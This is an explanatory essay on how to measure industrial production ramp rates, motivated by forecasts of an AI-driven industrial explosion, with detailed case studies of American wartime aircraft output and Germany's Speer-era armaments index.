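# Measuring industrial ramp rates: unit counts, value added, base effects and case selection

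## What a production ramp rate measures

A production ramp is a rapid, deliberate increase in the output of a product or an industry, and its ramp rate is the speed of that increase. Governments order ramps in wartime, and companies attempt them when demand exceeds what their factories can make. How fast a ramp looks depends heavily on what one counts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that American output of fighter aircraft grew to about 2.8 times its previous level each year during the Second World War, a rate that doubles output every eight months. The US economy as a whole grew by only half from 1941 to 1944, according to *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts. Its fastest growth in that period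 was 18.9 percent, in 1942, which is also the highest annual rate since 1930 in BEA's *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Even at that rate, an economy would take four years to double.

AI forecasters are interested in such figures because of a scenario they call the industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster once AI and robots can build more factories and more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives several reasons its speed matters, including that a country with an early lead could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. A takeoff estimate is a forecast of how fast AI capabilities, or the output and power that follow from them, will grow after AI can replace most human labour. Nobody has observed the growth of an automated economy, so some forecasters use a reference class, a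 set of past cases, to estimate what a new one will do. Denain and Rivière use surges in the production of aircraft, tanks, synthetic rubber, shells and drones as their reference class.

Other estimates start from national accounts. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, while today's economy takes decades. That is slower than the eight-month doubling for fighters, but the fighter figure covers one product and Binder's covers a whole economy. Most of the trouble with ramp rates comes from confusing these two kinds of measurement.

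### Multipliers and doubling times

The annual multiplier is output in one year divided by output in the year before. If output grows by a factor m every year, then after t years it stands at m to the power t times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2, solving for t and converting to months gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(m)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A multiplier of 2.8 gives 8.1 months. A multiplier of 1.25, which Denain and Rivière report for American fighters before the surge, gives 37 months, and the 1.189 of the 1942 economy gives 48.

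Doubling time is much more sensitive to the multiplier when growth is slow. Raising the multiplier from 1.1 to 1.2 shortens the doubling time by about three and a half years, while raising it from 2.8 to 2.9 shortens it by about eight days. A sloppy count therefore has little effect on the doubling time of a fast ramp, but a small error in measuring the growth of a whole economy changes its doubling time a lot. A doubling time only restates a rate, so it does not imply that anything doubled or that the rate lasted.

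Continuous growth rates and ratios of multipliers are both easy to mistake for annual multipliers. Economic models often use continuous growth rates, for which the doubling time in years is ln 2 divided by the rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series on how fast automated production could expand, reports a rate of 0.61 per year, which means a doubling in 1.1 years. Reading that rate as 61 percent annual growth would give a doubling time of almost a year and a half. A ratio of multipliers measures how much the pace of growth changed. When Denain and Rivière write that demand shocks accelerated growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times, they are dividing the annual multiplier after the shock by the one before it. For fighters, that is 2.8 divided by 1.25, or about 2.2.

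### Unit counts, size and quality

A unit count is the number of items produced, regardless of their size, quality or price. If a shipyard launches 100 barges of 500 tons each in one year and 200 barges of 250 tons each in the next, the count doubles but the total tonnage stays at 50,000. A count can also understate growth. If an aircraft plant goes from making 100 machines to 120, each twice as heavy as the old ones, its multiplier is 1.2 by count and 2.4 by weight. Weight is also an imperfect measure, because a better radio may add only a few kilograms but make an aircraft much more useful.

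The US Federal Reserve's monthly index of industrial production measures steel in tons and oil in barrels. However, the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production Methodology* lists computers, machinery and nuclear submarines as goods for which monthly changes in weight, length or simple unit counts have no useful meaning. For these goods, the Federal Reserve uses either detailed price and quantity data or data on inputs, mainly production workers' hours, multiplied by a productivity factor. As of 2021, 130 of the index's 296 series relied on inputs alone for their monthly movements.

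Estimating output as hours multiplied by assumed productivity also has a weakness in a ramp, because the estimate is only as accurate as the assumption. The Federal Reserve notes that output per hour tends to rise faster in expansions than in recessions. Its statisticians later correct the monthly estimates using fuller annual surveys.

### Gross output and value added

Barges and aircraft can be added together by their value in money, but the total depends on whether it includes what manufacturers bought from their suppliers. A manufacturer's gross output is essentially its sales revenue. Its value added is gross output minus the cost of the materials, energy, parts and services it bought from others and used up. In BEA's example of a kayak maker, gross output is kayak sales, and the intermediate inputs are fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. The remainder is value added, which covers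 the employee's pay, taxes and profit. Value added summed over all industries equals gross domestic product (GDP).

A hypothetical supply chain of three firms shows why the distinction matters. A steel mill with its own mine sells $10,000 of steel to an engine works and $20,000 to a tank plant. The engine works sells one engine to the tank plant for $40,000, and the tank plant sells one tank to the army for $100,000.

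| Firm | Gross output | Bought from the other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mill | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Engine works | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Tank plant | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $170,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |

The army has one tank worth $100,000, and total value added is also $100,000. Total gross output is $170,000, because the steel in the engine is counted first as steel, again as part of the engine and again as part of the tank.

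Counting steel three times doesn't distort a growth rate if all the firms grow at the same rate. If all three triple their sales, both totals triple. It does distort the rate when work moves from one firm to another, and buying in parts is one of the quicker ways to raise a factory's output. Suppose the tank plant used to build its own engines, buying $30,000 of steel per tank and adding $70,000 of value. A year later it ships three tanks instead of one and buys all three engines from outside. Its sales have risen from $100,000 to $300,000, a multiplier of 3 and a doubling time of under eight months. Its value added has risen from $70,000 to $120,000, a multiplier of 1.7 and a doubling time of about fifteen months, because the engine works did a good part of the extra work.

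The gap between the two measures is large in practice. For American equipment production in 2021, the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2023) lists a gross value of about $763 billion and value added of about $404 billion, or 53% of the gross value. The production index uses value added to weight each industry, which keeps the steel from being counted three times in the total. But it assumes that each industry's real value added moves in step with its gross output, so the series for tanks in the invented case would still triple.

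### Yearly production and the stock in existence

If a new factory makes 1,000 robots a year and none wear out, its annual production multiplier is 1, so production has no doubling time. The stock of robots still grows, from 1,000 at the end of the first year to 2,000 after two years, 4,000 after four and 8,000 after eight. A forecaster who looked only at the second year would wrongly conclude that the stock doubles every year.

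A stock's yearly growth rate is production divided by the stock at the start of the year, minus the share scrapped. When the stock is young, that first fraction is large, so steady production is enough for fast growth. When the stock is old, the fraction is small, and production can rise sharply while the stock grows slowly. For example, if there are 10,000 machines and yearly output jumps from 500 to 1,500, production triples but the stock grows by at most 15 percent. If production grew at a constant rate for long enough, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too. The two measures therefore differ mainly when production's growth rate changes, as it does during a ramp.

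For industrial robots, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts both yearly installations and the number in operation. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, 2 percent below the record set two years earlier, while the number in operation grew by 9 percent to 4.66 million. Based on these rounded figures, the stock rose by about 385,000, so roughly 150,000 of the new robots replaced old ones leaving service. By 2025 the stock had reached 5 million, more than double its level seven years before, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, whereas yearly installations had taken about ten years to double.

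Published doubling times for robots have the same ambiguity. Forethought counts the robots in existence and puts the most recent doubling at six years. Denain and Rivière count yearly production, and their recent trend for robotic arms implies a doubling every 98 months, a little over eight years. Different coverage and dates may explain some of the gap, but the two figures could differ even if both counted the same machines.

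### Expansion and conversion

Output of a product can rise through expansion, when someone builds new factories, or through conversion, when existing factories and workers switch from making something else. Suppose a region makes $900 million of cars and $100 million of tanks. A year later, after some of the car plants have switched, it makes $300 million of cars and $700 million of tanks. Tank output has a multiplier of 7 and a doubling time of just over four months, but the region's total output is $1 billion in both years. If the region had kept all its car plants and also built new tank plants, the tank multiplier would be the same, but total output would have grown to $1.6 billion.

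Growth through conversion is also limited by the number of car plants left to convert. Once tank output reaches $700 million, converting every remaining car plant can raise it only to $1 billion, less than half the increase needed for another doubling. Extrapolating the four-month doubling time even a few months further would mean assuming factories that do not exist.

Converting an existing factory can be faster than building a new one. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American car assembly plant can take 6 to 10 months, while a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. They see less advantage in conversion in China, where builders can finish a new plant in 6 to 9 months. BEA's *SCB Centennial Poster 1940s* notes that American manufacturers had to convert their plants for war production in the 1940s. Wartime ramp rates therefore reflect both conversion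 and new construction. Manufacturers can also raise output by using existing plants more heavily. American industry ran at 76.5 percent of capacity at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), so running at full capacity would give a one-time increase in output of about 31 percent.

Conversion is still relevant to AI. Forethought expects owners to reallocate existing capital to making robots before new factories become necessary. But the supply of suitable capital is limited. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that capital goods industries are a small fraction of current American production, and that rebuilding the economy around them is the binding constraint in the first years.

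### Starting points, prices and the choice of cases

A base effect is a high growth rate that arises because the starting quantity was small. A workshop that goes from 10 drones a year to 100 has multiplied its output by 10, while an industry that already makes 10,000 and adds the same 90 has grown by less than 1 percent. Central bankers use the term slightly differently, to mean the effect of last year's price movements on this year's inflation rate. The European Central Bank's *Base effects and their impact on HICP inflation in early 2005* (2005) acknowledges that deciding which movements count as unusual always takes judgement. Production figures also take judgement, because no rule fixes how small a base must be before one should distrust the growth rate. Denain and Rivière distrust their own six-month doubling time for humanoid robots partly because the base is small.

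The base period is the date or span that an index sets to 100. Eurostat's *Base year* (2024), from the European Union's statistical office, recommends a "normal" year without major disturbances. In principle, changing the base period doesn't affect growth rates, because it divides every value by the same number, but it does change the index level. The same output may be 150 against a good year and 300 against a slump year in which output was half as high. A report that output tripled since the slump would therefore include the recovery to the good year's level.

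Price weights are the prices that statisticians use to add unlike goods into one index, and changing them alters growth rates. Suppose an economy makes 10 radios and 100 loaves of bread in the first year, then 100 radios and 100 loaves in the second. The price of a radio falls from $10 to $2, while bread stays at $1. At first-year prices, output rises from $200 to $1,100, a multiplier of 5.5. At second-year prices, it rises from $120 to $300, a multiplier of 2.5. Both multipliers are valid, and the Federal Reserve's index uses the geometric mean of the two kinds of calculation, which here would be 3.7.

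Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they succeeded. Suppose ten programmes try to ramp up, and eight reach a multiplier of 1.2 while two reach 3. A historian who remembers only the famous two will report that a determined effort achieves a multiplier of 3, although the average of all ten is 1.56.

### Matching the measure to the claim

The right measure depends on the takeoff claim. If the claim is that a state with advanced AI could arm itself within a year or two, the number and quality of weapons delivered is close to the right measure, along with the stock that survives use. Output from converted factories counts in full here, because a tank from an old car plant is as good as a tank from a new plant. A claim that robots will take over most manual work is about the stock of robots, so yearly production matters only through its effect on that stock.

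The claim that a whole industrial economy could double every year requires the strongest evidence. The total must count steel only once, not again in the products made from it, and the growth must not come from shutting down other production, such as car plants. Binder deliberately measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, arguing that automation would upend the prices any conversion relies on. That choice is defensible, but it means that neither a count of fighters nor a GDP series can be used to test his figure directly. Each historical ramp therefore has to be checked for whether the measure people recorded is the one the takeoff claim requires.

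## American aircraft production, 1940 to 1944, in seven measures

The American aircraft industry of the Second World War makes a good first case because *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces (AAF), reports its growth by seven measures. According to the chapter, the industry grew about 12-fold between 1940 and 1944 measured by factory floor space, and 45-fold measured by the weight of the planes.

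| Measure | 1940 | 1944 | Ratio | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,028 | 96,318 | 16 | 2.0 | 12.0 months |
| Airframe weight, with spare parts | 24.6 million lb | 1,101 million lb | 45 | 2.6 | 8.8 months |
| Engines | 15,513 | 256,912 | 17 | 2.0 | 11.9 months |
| Engine horsepower | 16 million | 431 million | 27 | 2.3 | 10.1 months |
| Value | $552 million | $16,745 million | 30 | 2.3 | 9.8 months |
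| Workers | n/a | n/a | perhaps 16 | 2.0 | 12.0 months |
| Floor space | n/a | n/a | perhaps 12 | 1.9 | 13.4 months |

The doubling times are 48 × ln 2 / ln(ratio), which assumes steady growth over the four years. An airframe is a plane's body, wings and tail, without the engines. The ratios for workers and floor space are rough because the aircraft companies subcontracted so much work that nobody had an exact count.

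Measuring output by weight instead of number nearly triples the ratio but shortens the doubling time by only about a quarter. But if a forecaster extended both rates for ten years, the industry measured by weight would have grown 13 times as much as the industry measured by number.

Output grew faster than either of the inputs, workers and floor space, so floor space is the better measure of how fast a country can add factories. It has the longest doubling time in the table. For the prime contractors alone (the firms that dealt directly with the government), floor space grew only eight- or ninefold, doubling every 15 or 16 months.

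### Checking the 1940 figures

Every ratio in the table depends on a 1940 figure, but the one for engines, 15,513, covers only July to December. The yearly engine figures in *The Production Record*, including those for early 1945, add up to 802,161, exactly the total that the official history gives for the 62 months from July 1940 to August 1945. The 16-fold rise reported in the official history therefore compares half a year with a full year.

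An approximate correction for this error gives a doubling time for engine production of about 15 months instead of 12. In the second half of 1940, manufacturers were making engines at a rate of about 31,000 a year. Production grew by a factor of 8.3 in the 45 months from the middle of that half-year, 1 October 1940, to the middle of 1944.

The horsepower figure may have the same problem, but more likely it covers all twelve months. Sixteen million horsepower across 15,513 engines averages about 1,030 each, which seems high for a year when small engines for training planes outnumbered larger ones for combat planes. If the figure does have the same problem, horsepower doubled every 12 months rather than every 10.

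Prices suggest that the dollar value, $552 million, covers the full year too. Dividing it by the full year's airframe weight gives about $22 a pound, against $15 in 1944, a fall of about a third. If the $552 million covered only the second half of 1940, the cost would have been $41 a pound and would have fallen by more than 60 percent. The prices of individual models fell much less than that between 1939–41 and 1944, with the average cost falling by 32 percent for a B-17 heavy bomber and 24 percent for a P-47 fighter.

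The plane counts cover all of 1940. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a section of the AAF's statistical digest, lists the planes that the services accepted from the factories each month. The monthly figures for 1940 add up to 6,028, including 3,814 in the second half. The digest also gives full-year airframe weights, evidently without spare parts, of 23.1 million pounds for 1940 and 961 million for 1944, a 42-fold increase. Spare parts therefore account for only a little of the 45-fold rise in the official history.

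The 1940 and 1944 figures may not be fully comparable, because the table counts only military planes. American companies also built 6,785 civilian planes in 1940, but had stopped by 1943. Total production, including civilian planes, rose from about 12,800 to 96,300, or 7.5 times, and doubled every 16 or 17 months. Part of the growth in military production therefore came from aircraft companies switching from civilian to military planes. Including civilian planes has a much smaller effect on total weight, since most were light private planes.

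### From trainers to heavy bombers

Weight grew so much faster than numbers mainly because the factories shifted from trainers to bombers. The AAF had to train its pilots before it could use a large fleet. The yearly figures below come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, with the very heavy B-29 included among the heavy bombers.

| Type | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Average airframe, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
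| Trainers | 2,731 | 9,376 | 17,632 | 19,942 | 7,578 | 2,500 lb |
| Fighters | 1,689 | 4,421 | 10,780 | 24,005 | 38,895 | 5,500 lb |
| Light and medium bombers | 1,133 | 3,800 | 10,016 | 19,746 | 18,674 | 10,400 lb |
| Heavy bombers | 61 | 319 | 2,618 | 9,616 | 16,334 | 25,500 lb |
| Transports | 290 | 532 | 1,985 | 7,013 | 9,834 | 11,600 lb |
| Reconnaissance and communications | 124 | 997 | 4,644 | 5,111 | 3,957 | 900 lb |
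| All | 6,028 | 19,445 | 47,675 | 85,433 | 95,272 | 10,100 lb |

A trainer and a heavy bomber each add one to a unit count, although the bomber's airframe weighed ten times as much. Trainers fell from 45 percent of all planes in 1940 to 8 percent in 1944, while heavy bombers rose from 1 percent to 17 percent. Over the same period, the average airframe weight rose from about 3,800 pounds to 10,100.

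Planes of each type also became heavier. The average fighter airframe grew from about 3,200 pounds to 5,500. If every type had kept its 1940 weight and only the mix had changed, the average plane in 1944 would have weighed about 7,500 pounds. The changing mix therefore explains roughly two-thirds of the increase in average weight (measured in logarithms), and heavier designs explain the rest.

Dollar values provide a check on whether weight overstates the ramp, since a pound of airframe is not a fixed amount of industrial work. They include engines and equipment, and they rose 30-fold, but they are in each year's prices, which fell. If the cost of a given plane fell by between a quarter and a third, as it did for most models, then output at constant prices grew roughly 40- to 45-fold. That is close to the growth in weight, even before allowing for the extra armour, guns and radios in the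 later planes. The sixteen-fold rise in the number of planes is therefore too low a measure of growth for almost any purpose other than counting planes.

For Germany, by contrast, a count of planes overstates the growth in output. According to *The Production Record*, German factories turned to small fighters as the war went against them, and their average airframe shrank from about 7,000 pounds in 1941 to a little over 4,000 in 1944. The number of German planes rose by almost 60 percent between 1943 and 1944, but their total weight rose by only 23 percent. At those rates, the number of planes would double in about 18 months and their total weight in about 40. Correcting a unit count for size therefore requires knowing whether production shifted toward larger or smaller planes.

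In the table, American fighter production grew by a factor of 2.6 in 1941, 2.4 in 1942, 2.2 in 1943 and 1.6 in 1944. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 2.8 a year is higher than any of these, so it must rest on a different span of years or on different data. Over the four years, the digest's figures give an annual multiplier of 2.2 and a doubling time of 10.6 months, compared with eight months in their estimate.

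### More workers, and more output from each

Levenson's *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, put employment in the whole industry at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. That is a 21-fold rise, well above the 16-fold estimate in the official history.

The choice of months can account for much of the gap between two growth ratios. Levenson's monthly figures for the prime contractors show a 17-fold increase in workers, from 77,600 in January 1940 to 1.33 million in November 1943. But the companies more than doubled their workforce during 1940, so January is a poor guide to that year. Average employment was about 123,000 in 1940 and about 1.23 million in the first eight months of 1944. That is a tenfold increase, the same as the official history reports for prime contractors. Both ratios are correct,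 but only the second is comparable with a rise in yearly output.

Levenson also recorded how much each worker produced. Between January 1941 and May 1944, the weight of airframes the services accepted each month rose 30-fold, from 3.4 million to 102.4 million pounds. The number of airframe workers, including an estimate for subcontractors, rose 6.6-fold, and the monthly weight per worker rose 4.6-fold, from 21 pounds to 96. Together, these two increases account for the 30-fold rise (6.6 × 4.6 ≈ 30).

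Growth in output per worker and growth in the workforce mattered at different times. Output per worker doubled between early 1941 and the summer of 1942, partly because people worked longer hours. It then stalled until the spring of 1943, while the workforce doubled. In the 14 months from March 1943 to May 1944, the workforce hardly grew, but monthly output doubled again, from 51 million pounds to 102 million.

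*The Production Record* concludes that new production techniques contributed more than any other factor. That is true of the last doubling but hard to defend for 1940 to 1944 as a whole, because the history's own figures imply that 16 times as many workers each produced about 2.8 times as much. In the history's defence, the new techniques also helped the workforce grow. Before the war, skilled mechanics built planes one at a time from the floor up, adjusting parts as they went. Moving assembly lines and specialised tools allowed companies to hire unskilled people, whom they could never have trained as mechanics in time.

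### Work after the count

The services counted a plane when they accepted it from the factory, even if it was not yet ready for combat. Crews in different theatres needed different guns, radios, armour and fuel tanks, and the requirements kept changing. Making every change on the assembly line would have repeatedly stopped production, so the AAF let the factories build standard models and then sent the planes to modification centres, which altered them for their missions. The first opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and twelve were working by July.

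The plane count leaves out this extra work, so it somewhat overstates growth. At their peak, the centres employed more than 45,000 people. The AAF's own repair depots did 40 to 50 percent of all modification work at the end of 1943, and two large depots in Europe with about 28,000 men spent most of their effort on it in 1944. If the repair depots needed as many people per job as the centres did, fewer than 120,000 people were modifying planes, or about 6 percent of the industry's peak workforce.

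Some accounts put modification at a quarter to half of all labour on military aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. Even if the factories had done all of the work on the planes of 1940 but only half of it in 1944, their output would still have risen eightfold instead of 16-fold, with a doubling time of 16 months instead of 12. Levenson also noted that by late 1944 many airframe plants could make the changes themselves, so the omission was shrinking.

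Spare parts were a more serious problem early in the ramp. The White House wanted as many planes as possible and manufacturers wanted a good delivery record, so manufacturers sometimes kept to schedule by neglecting spares. By the summer of 1941, according to *The Production Record*, the army had to use about a fifth of its new planes for parts. That May, one fighter group reported that 30 percent of its planes could not fly for lack of spares. The production count included all of these planes. When people judge a ramp by finished units, manufacturers tend to neglect whatever keeps those units working, so a forecast based on the count will tend to overstate usable output.

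### The small base of 1940

The four-year averages don't show how much growth slowed, so the next table uses the yearly totals from *Airplanes*, a web page on war production that reproduces figures from the AAF digest. These totals differ from those in the official history by about 5 percent in 1941 and by almost nothing in 1944. For 1940, the table uses the full-year figure of 6,028.

| Year | Military aircraft | Increase | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
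|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 1941 | 18,466 | 12,438 | 3.1 | 7.4 months |
| 1942 | 46,907 | 28,441 | 2.5 | 8.9 months |
| 1943 | 84,853 | 37,946 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,270 | 11,417 | 1.1 | 66 months |

The multiplier was highest in 1941, when annual output rose by 12,438 planes from a base of 6,028. In 1943 output rose by three times as many planes, but the multiplier was much lower because the base was 46,907.

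A small base also magnifies errors in the base itself. The 1940 figure in *Airplanes*, 3,611 planes, covers only July to December, according to a footnote. A reader who misses the footnote will calculate a multiplier of 5.1 for 1941 and a doubling time of five months, instead of 3.1 and more than seven months. The same mistake raises the four-year ratio from 16 to 27 and shortens its doubling time from 12 months to 10. Doubling the half-year figure only partly corrects the error. Output was lower in the first half of the year, so the resulting 7,222 planes is too high and the 1941 multiplier of 2.6 is too low.

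Moving the base back to 1939 makes the ramp look larger still. By 1944, the value of yearly aircraft output was about 70 times its 1939 level and the weight about 64 times. Although the total multiple for weight is larger from 1939, growth was slower because it was spread over five years. The weight doubled every 10 months, compared with every 8.8 months when measured from 1940. Military plane output rose to 45 times the 2,141 built in 1939, doubling every 11 months, compared with every 12 months from 1940. The two doubling times probably move in opposite directions because the 1939 weight includes civilian planes.

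### Equal additions to a small industry

Rapid early growth does not require accelerating construction. Suppose an industry can make b planes a year at the start, and builders add enough capacity every year for another a planes. After n years it makes b + na planes, and its multiplier in year n is

1 + a / (b + (n − 1)a)

If an industry starts with an output of 10 and adds 100 each year, its output rises to 110, 210, 310 and 410, and the yearly multipliers are 11, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3. If it starts at 100 and adds the same amount, the multipliers are 2, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.25. The first industry appears to grow much faster at first, although both add the same output each year. After enough years, the starting output hardly matters, and both multipliers are close to 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of years elapsed.

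In this model, output takes b/a years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Growth is exponential only if the yearly additions grow in proportion to output. That could happen in industries that use their own products to expand, but bomber manufacturing is not one of them.

The yearly increases are therefore a better test of acceleration than the multipliers. American aircraft production fits neither equal yearly increases nor a constant multiplier well. Equal increases would have been about 22,600 planes a year, with multipliers of 4.7, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.3. The actual increases grew for three years, so the base effect cannot explain the whole ramp. But if the 1941 multiplier had lasted, the industry would have made about 531,000 planes in 1944, more than five times its actual output.

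Heavy bombers show the largest base effect. According to *The Production Record*, annual output rose from 313 in 1941 to 2,576 in 1942, a multiplier of 8.2 and a doubling time of four months. The next year the multiplier was only 3.7, although output grew by 6,909 bombers, compared with 2,263 in 1942. The 1942 increase also depended on years of earlier work. Boeing had begun designing the B-17 in August 1934, and the army accepted the 500th only in April 1942. Until June 1940, no production contract had covered more than 25 B-17s.

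### Why growth slowed

Growth can slow because producers cannot expand any faster or because customers have enough. Until the autumn of 1943, the main limit was supply. President Roosevelt had asked for 60,000 planes in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, and the industry fell far short of both targets. *War Production in 1944* (1945), by the War Production Board, the agency that directed the American war economy, describes a series of bottlenecks. New factories needed machine tools, the tools then used up metal faster than the mills could make it, and once metal was plentiful, components ran short. Aircraft companies also lacked experienced managers. The five largest airframe firms employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later.

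In 1944, demand became the more important limit on production. Monthly acceptances peaked in March at about 9,100 planes and had fallen to about 6,600 by December. The services needed far fewer trainers. The total count rose by 12 percent that year, but the count excluding trainers rose by 34 percent. The War Production Board reports that each quarterly aircraft schedule was lower than the one before, partly because combat losses were lower than the services had expected. Factories and materials were in surplus for much of the year, and the government had cancelled three new aluminium plants at the end of 1943.

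Supply still mattered for some models. The Board listed the B-29, heavy transports and jets among its critical programmes, and it lowered some schedules because design changes or shortages had made them impossible to meet. Labour is harder to classify as a supply problem, because some of the shortage resulted from falling demand. Employment in the industry fell by 14 percent between its peak and August 1944, and the Board complained that certain skills were scarce in some places. But it also said that cutbacks, and rumours of cutbacks, had driven away workers who could not quickly be replaced.

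The two explanations bias a forecast in opposite directions. Where supply was the limit, the early multipliers overstate what the industry could have sustained, and extending them gives figures like the 531,000 planes above. Where demand was the limit, the low multiplier of 1944 understates what the factories could have produced, and including it makes the ramp look too slow. Leaving out 1944 shortens the average doubling time from 12 months to 9.4 by number, and from 8.8 to 7.3 by weight. But it also gives more influence to 1941, when the base was smallest.

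The growth from 1942 to 1943 is least affected by both problems, since the industry was already large and, for most of that time, the armed services still wanted more planes than manufacturers could deliver. At that year's growth rate, the number of planes produced doubles in 14 months and their total weight in nine and a half.

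## Output indices in Germany and the Soviet Union: base dates, coverage and price weights

Pounds of airframe are a workable common measure for aircraft, but no physical unit covers aircraft, tanks, shells and warships together, so an index of a whole arms industry has to use price weights. Such an index can mislead even if every count in it is correct, because it also depends on the choice of base date, producers and prices.

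Nazi Germany's armaments index shows how much starting date and coverage can matter. Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, and his ministry's index more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, while Allied air raids were increasing. Many observers called it a miracle. A tripling in two and a half years means an annual multiplier of about 1.55 and a doubling time of 19 months. That is slower than the growth of American aircraft production, but the index covers all kinds of weapons and starts when Germany had already been at war for more than two years.

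*Demystifying the German “Armament Miracle” During World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) examines both the index and the usual explanation for its rise. The ministry generally valued weapons at their 1943 prices, but it measured aircraft, about 40 percent of armaments production, by the weight of the bombers and fighters. Neither choice looks like an attempt to exaggerate growth. Prices from the middle of a period are a reasonable compromise between early and late ones, and measuring aircraft by weight showed less growth in 1944 than counting them would have, since the number of planes rose much faster than their total weight.

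### The faults of Speer's index

Speer's administration deliberately set the index to 100 in January and February 1942, when production was comparatively low. The index had no earlier values, so every comparison started from this low base. If output in those two months was 20 percent below its normal level, output rose 2.4-fold from that normal level instead of threefold, and the doubling time was 24 months instead of 19.

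The late start also left out the significant rise in German armaments production between 1938 and 1940, well before Speer's appointment. A chart that begins in 1942 makes the later growth look like his work rather than the continuation of a ramp that began before the war.

The index also included weapons from occupied countries. In occupied Poland, production for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. Arado, one of the larger German aircraft firms, received components and complete aircraft from Denmark, France and the Sudetenland.

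Including foreign output inflates a growth rate only if that output grows faster than domestic output, and the effect here may have been modest. If occupied countries supplied a tenth of production in early 1942, and their output then quadrupled while the total tripled, production inside Germany still rose 2.9-fold. Including foreign output does more to distort productivity estimates that divide the total by the number of workers inside Germany.

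The ministry's index also counted older equipment, including aircraft, that workshops had only repaired after minor damage. The repair department at Junkers, which designed the Ju 88 bomber, was booming in 1942–43. If the statisticians entered a repaired bomber at its full weight, it raised the index as much as a new one, though it took a fraction of the work.

Budraß and colleagues conclude that the index may considerably overstate the output of new weapons within Germany's traditional borders. They don't doubt that production rose, but they give no figure for the overstatement.

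### The case for Speer

Historians usually explain the rise in German armaments production by higher labour productivity. They rely on rough estimates that the economist Rolf Wagenführ published after the war. In these estimates, armaments production tripled between the start of 1942 and the summer of 1944, while the number of armaments workers inside Germany grew by only 30 percent. Output per worker would then have risen 2.3-fold in two and a half years. Wagenführ acknowledged that this might be too high, because production in occupied countries was growing.

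Speer's reforms could plausibly have raised productivity. He cut the number of weapon types, which let firms make each type in larger quantities. He also limited minor design changes, which had forced firms to keep adapting their equipment, and abolished polishing and lacquering that did nothing for a weapon's destructive power. Finally, he made firms share their methods in joint committees so the less efficient could copy the best.

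In May 1942 the government also replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed-price contracts. The state had been paying each firm's actual costs plus a percentage of them as profit, so a firm earned more by spending more. With a fixed price, a firm that produced more cheaply than expected could keep at least part of the difference. Without this change, firms would have had little reason to use Speer's other reforms.

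The timing also fits, and the economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote in 1946 that Speer's administration was the German war economy's one great success. But this case relies on government documents, national statistics and Speer's own memoirs, which cannot establish whether firms changed their methods in 1942 or earlier.

### Evidence from seven aircraft firms

Budraß and colleagues used a state-owned auditing company's annual reports on six aircraft firms and the company files of a seventh, Henschel. The seven firms represented about half of Germany's aircraft producers. Six of them made the Ju 88 or parts of it under a programme that the government set up in 1938.

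Official book values understated the growth of the firms' plants because the state let firms write off equipment faster than it wore out, and leased factories did not appear on the balance sheet. The researchers corrected for both where they had the data. The table gives average annual growth, with the productivity figures for several years combined into one rate.

| | Before 1941 | 1941 | After 1941 |
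|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assets, corrected | 18.3% | 16.3% | 8.3% |
| Blue-collar workers | 24.5% | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| Value added per blue-collar worker | 14.5% | 6.0% | 3.6% |

These firms' plants and workforces kept growing, although explanations based on productivity alone had implicitly treated both as roughly constant. After 1941 the workforce grew faster than value added per worker. Productivity grew fastest in 1938 and 1939, at 17.3 percent a year.

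Several reforms credited to Speer also began earlier in this industry. The aviation ministry had introduced fixed-price contracts in spring 1937. The Ju 88 programme concentrated firms on a few types and components from 1938, and Junkers shared its designs and methods with the other participants. By the end of 1941 the firms had largely mastered production of the new bomber. Speer took office a few weeks later, during a seasonal downturn.

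Much of the additional labour came from outside Germany. The army was drafting German men, so aircraft firms increasingly used foreign civilians (many of them forced to work) and prisoners. At Junkers, foreign civilians made up more than a third of all employees in September 1943. At Heinkel's plant in Oranienburg, an extreme case, concentration camp prisoners rose from 11 percent of blue-collar workers in September 1942 to 53 percent in March 1944. The growth rate of German aircraft production is therefore a poor guide to how fast a country could expand production with its own workers.

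The productivity figures for 1942 and 1943 are probably too low, because they are calculated at each year's prices and aircraft were getting cheaper. At Junkers, the cost of producing a Ju 88 fell by 33 percent between the accounting years 1940–41 and 1942–43. Value added per worker in the seven firms rose by about 7 percent from 1941 to 1943. If all their prices had fallen by a third, the rise at constant prices would have been about 60 percent. This estimate is rough because prices lagged behind costs and the firms also made other aircraft. Budraß and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that longer working hours at least partly offset it.

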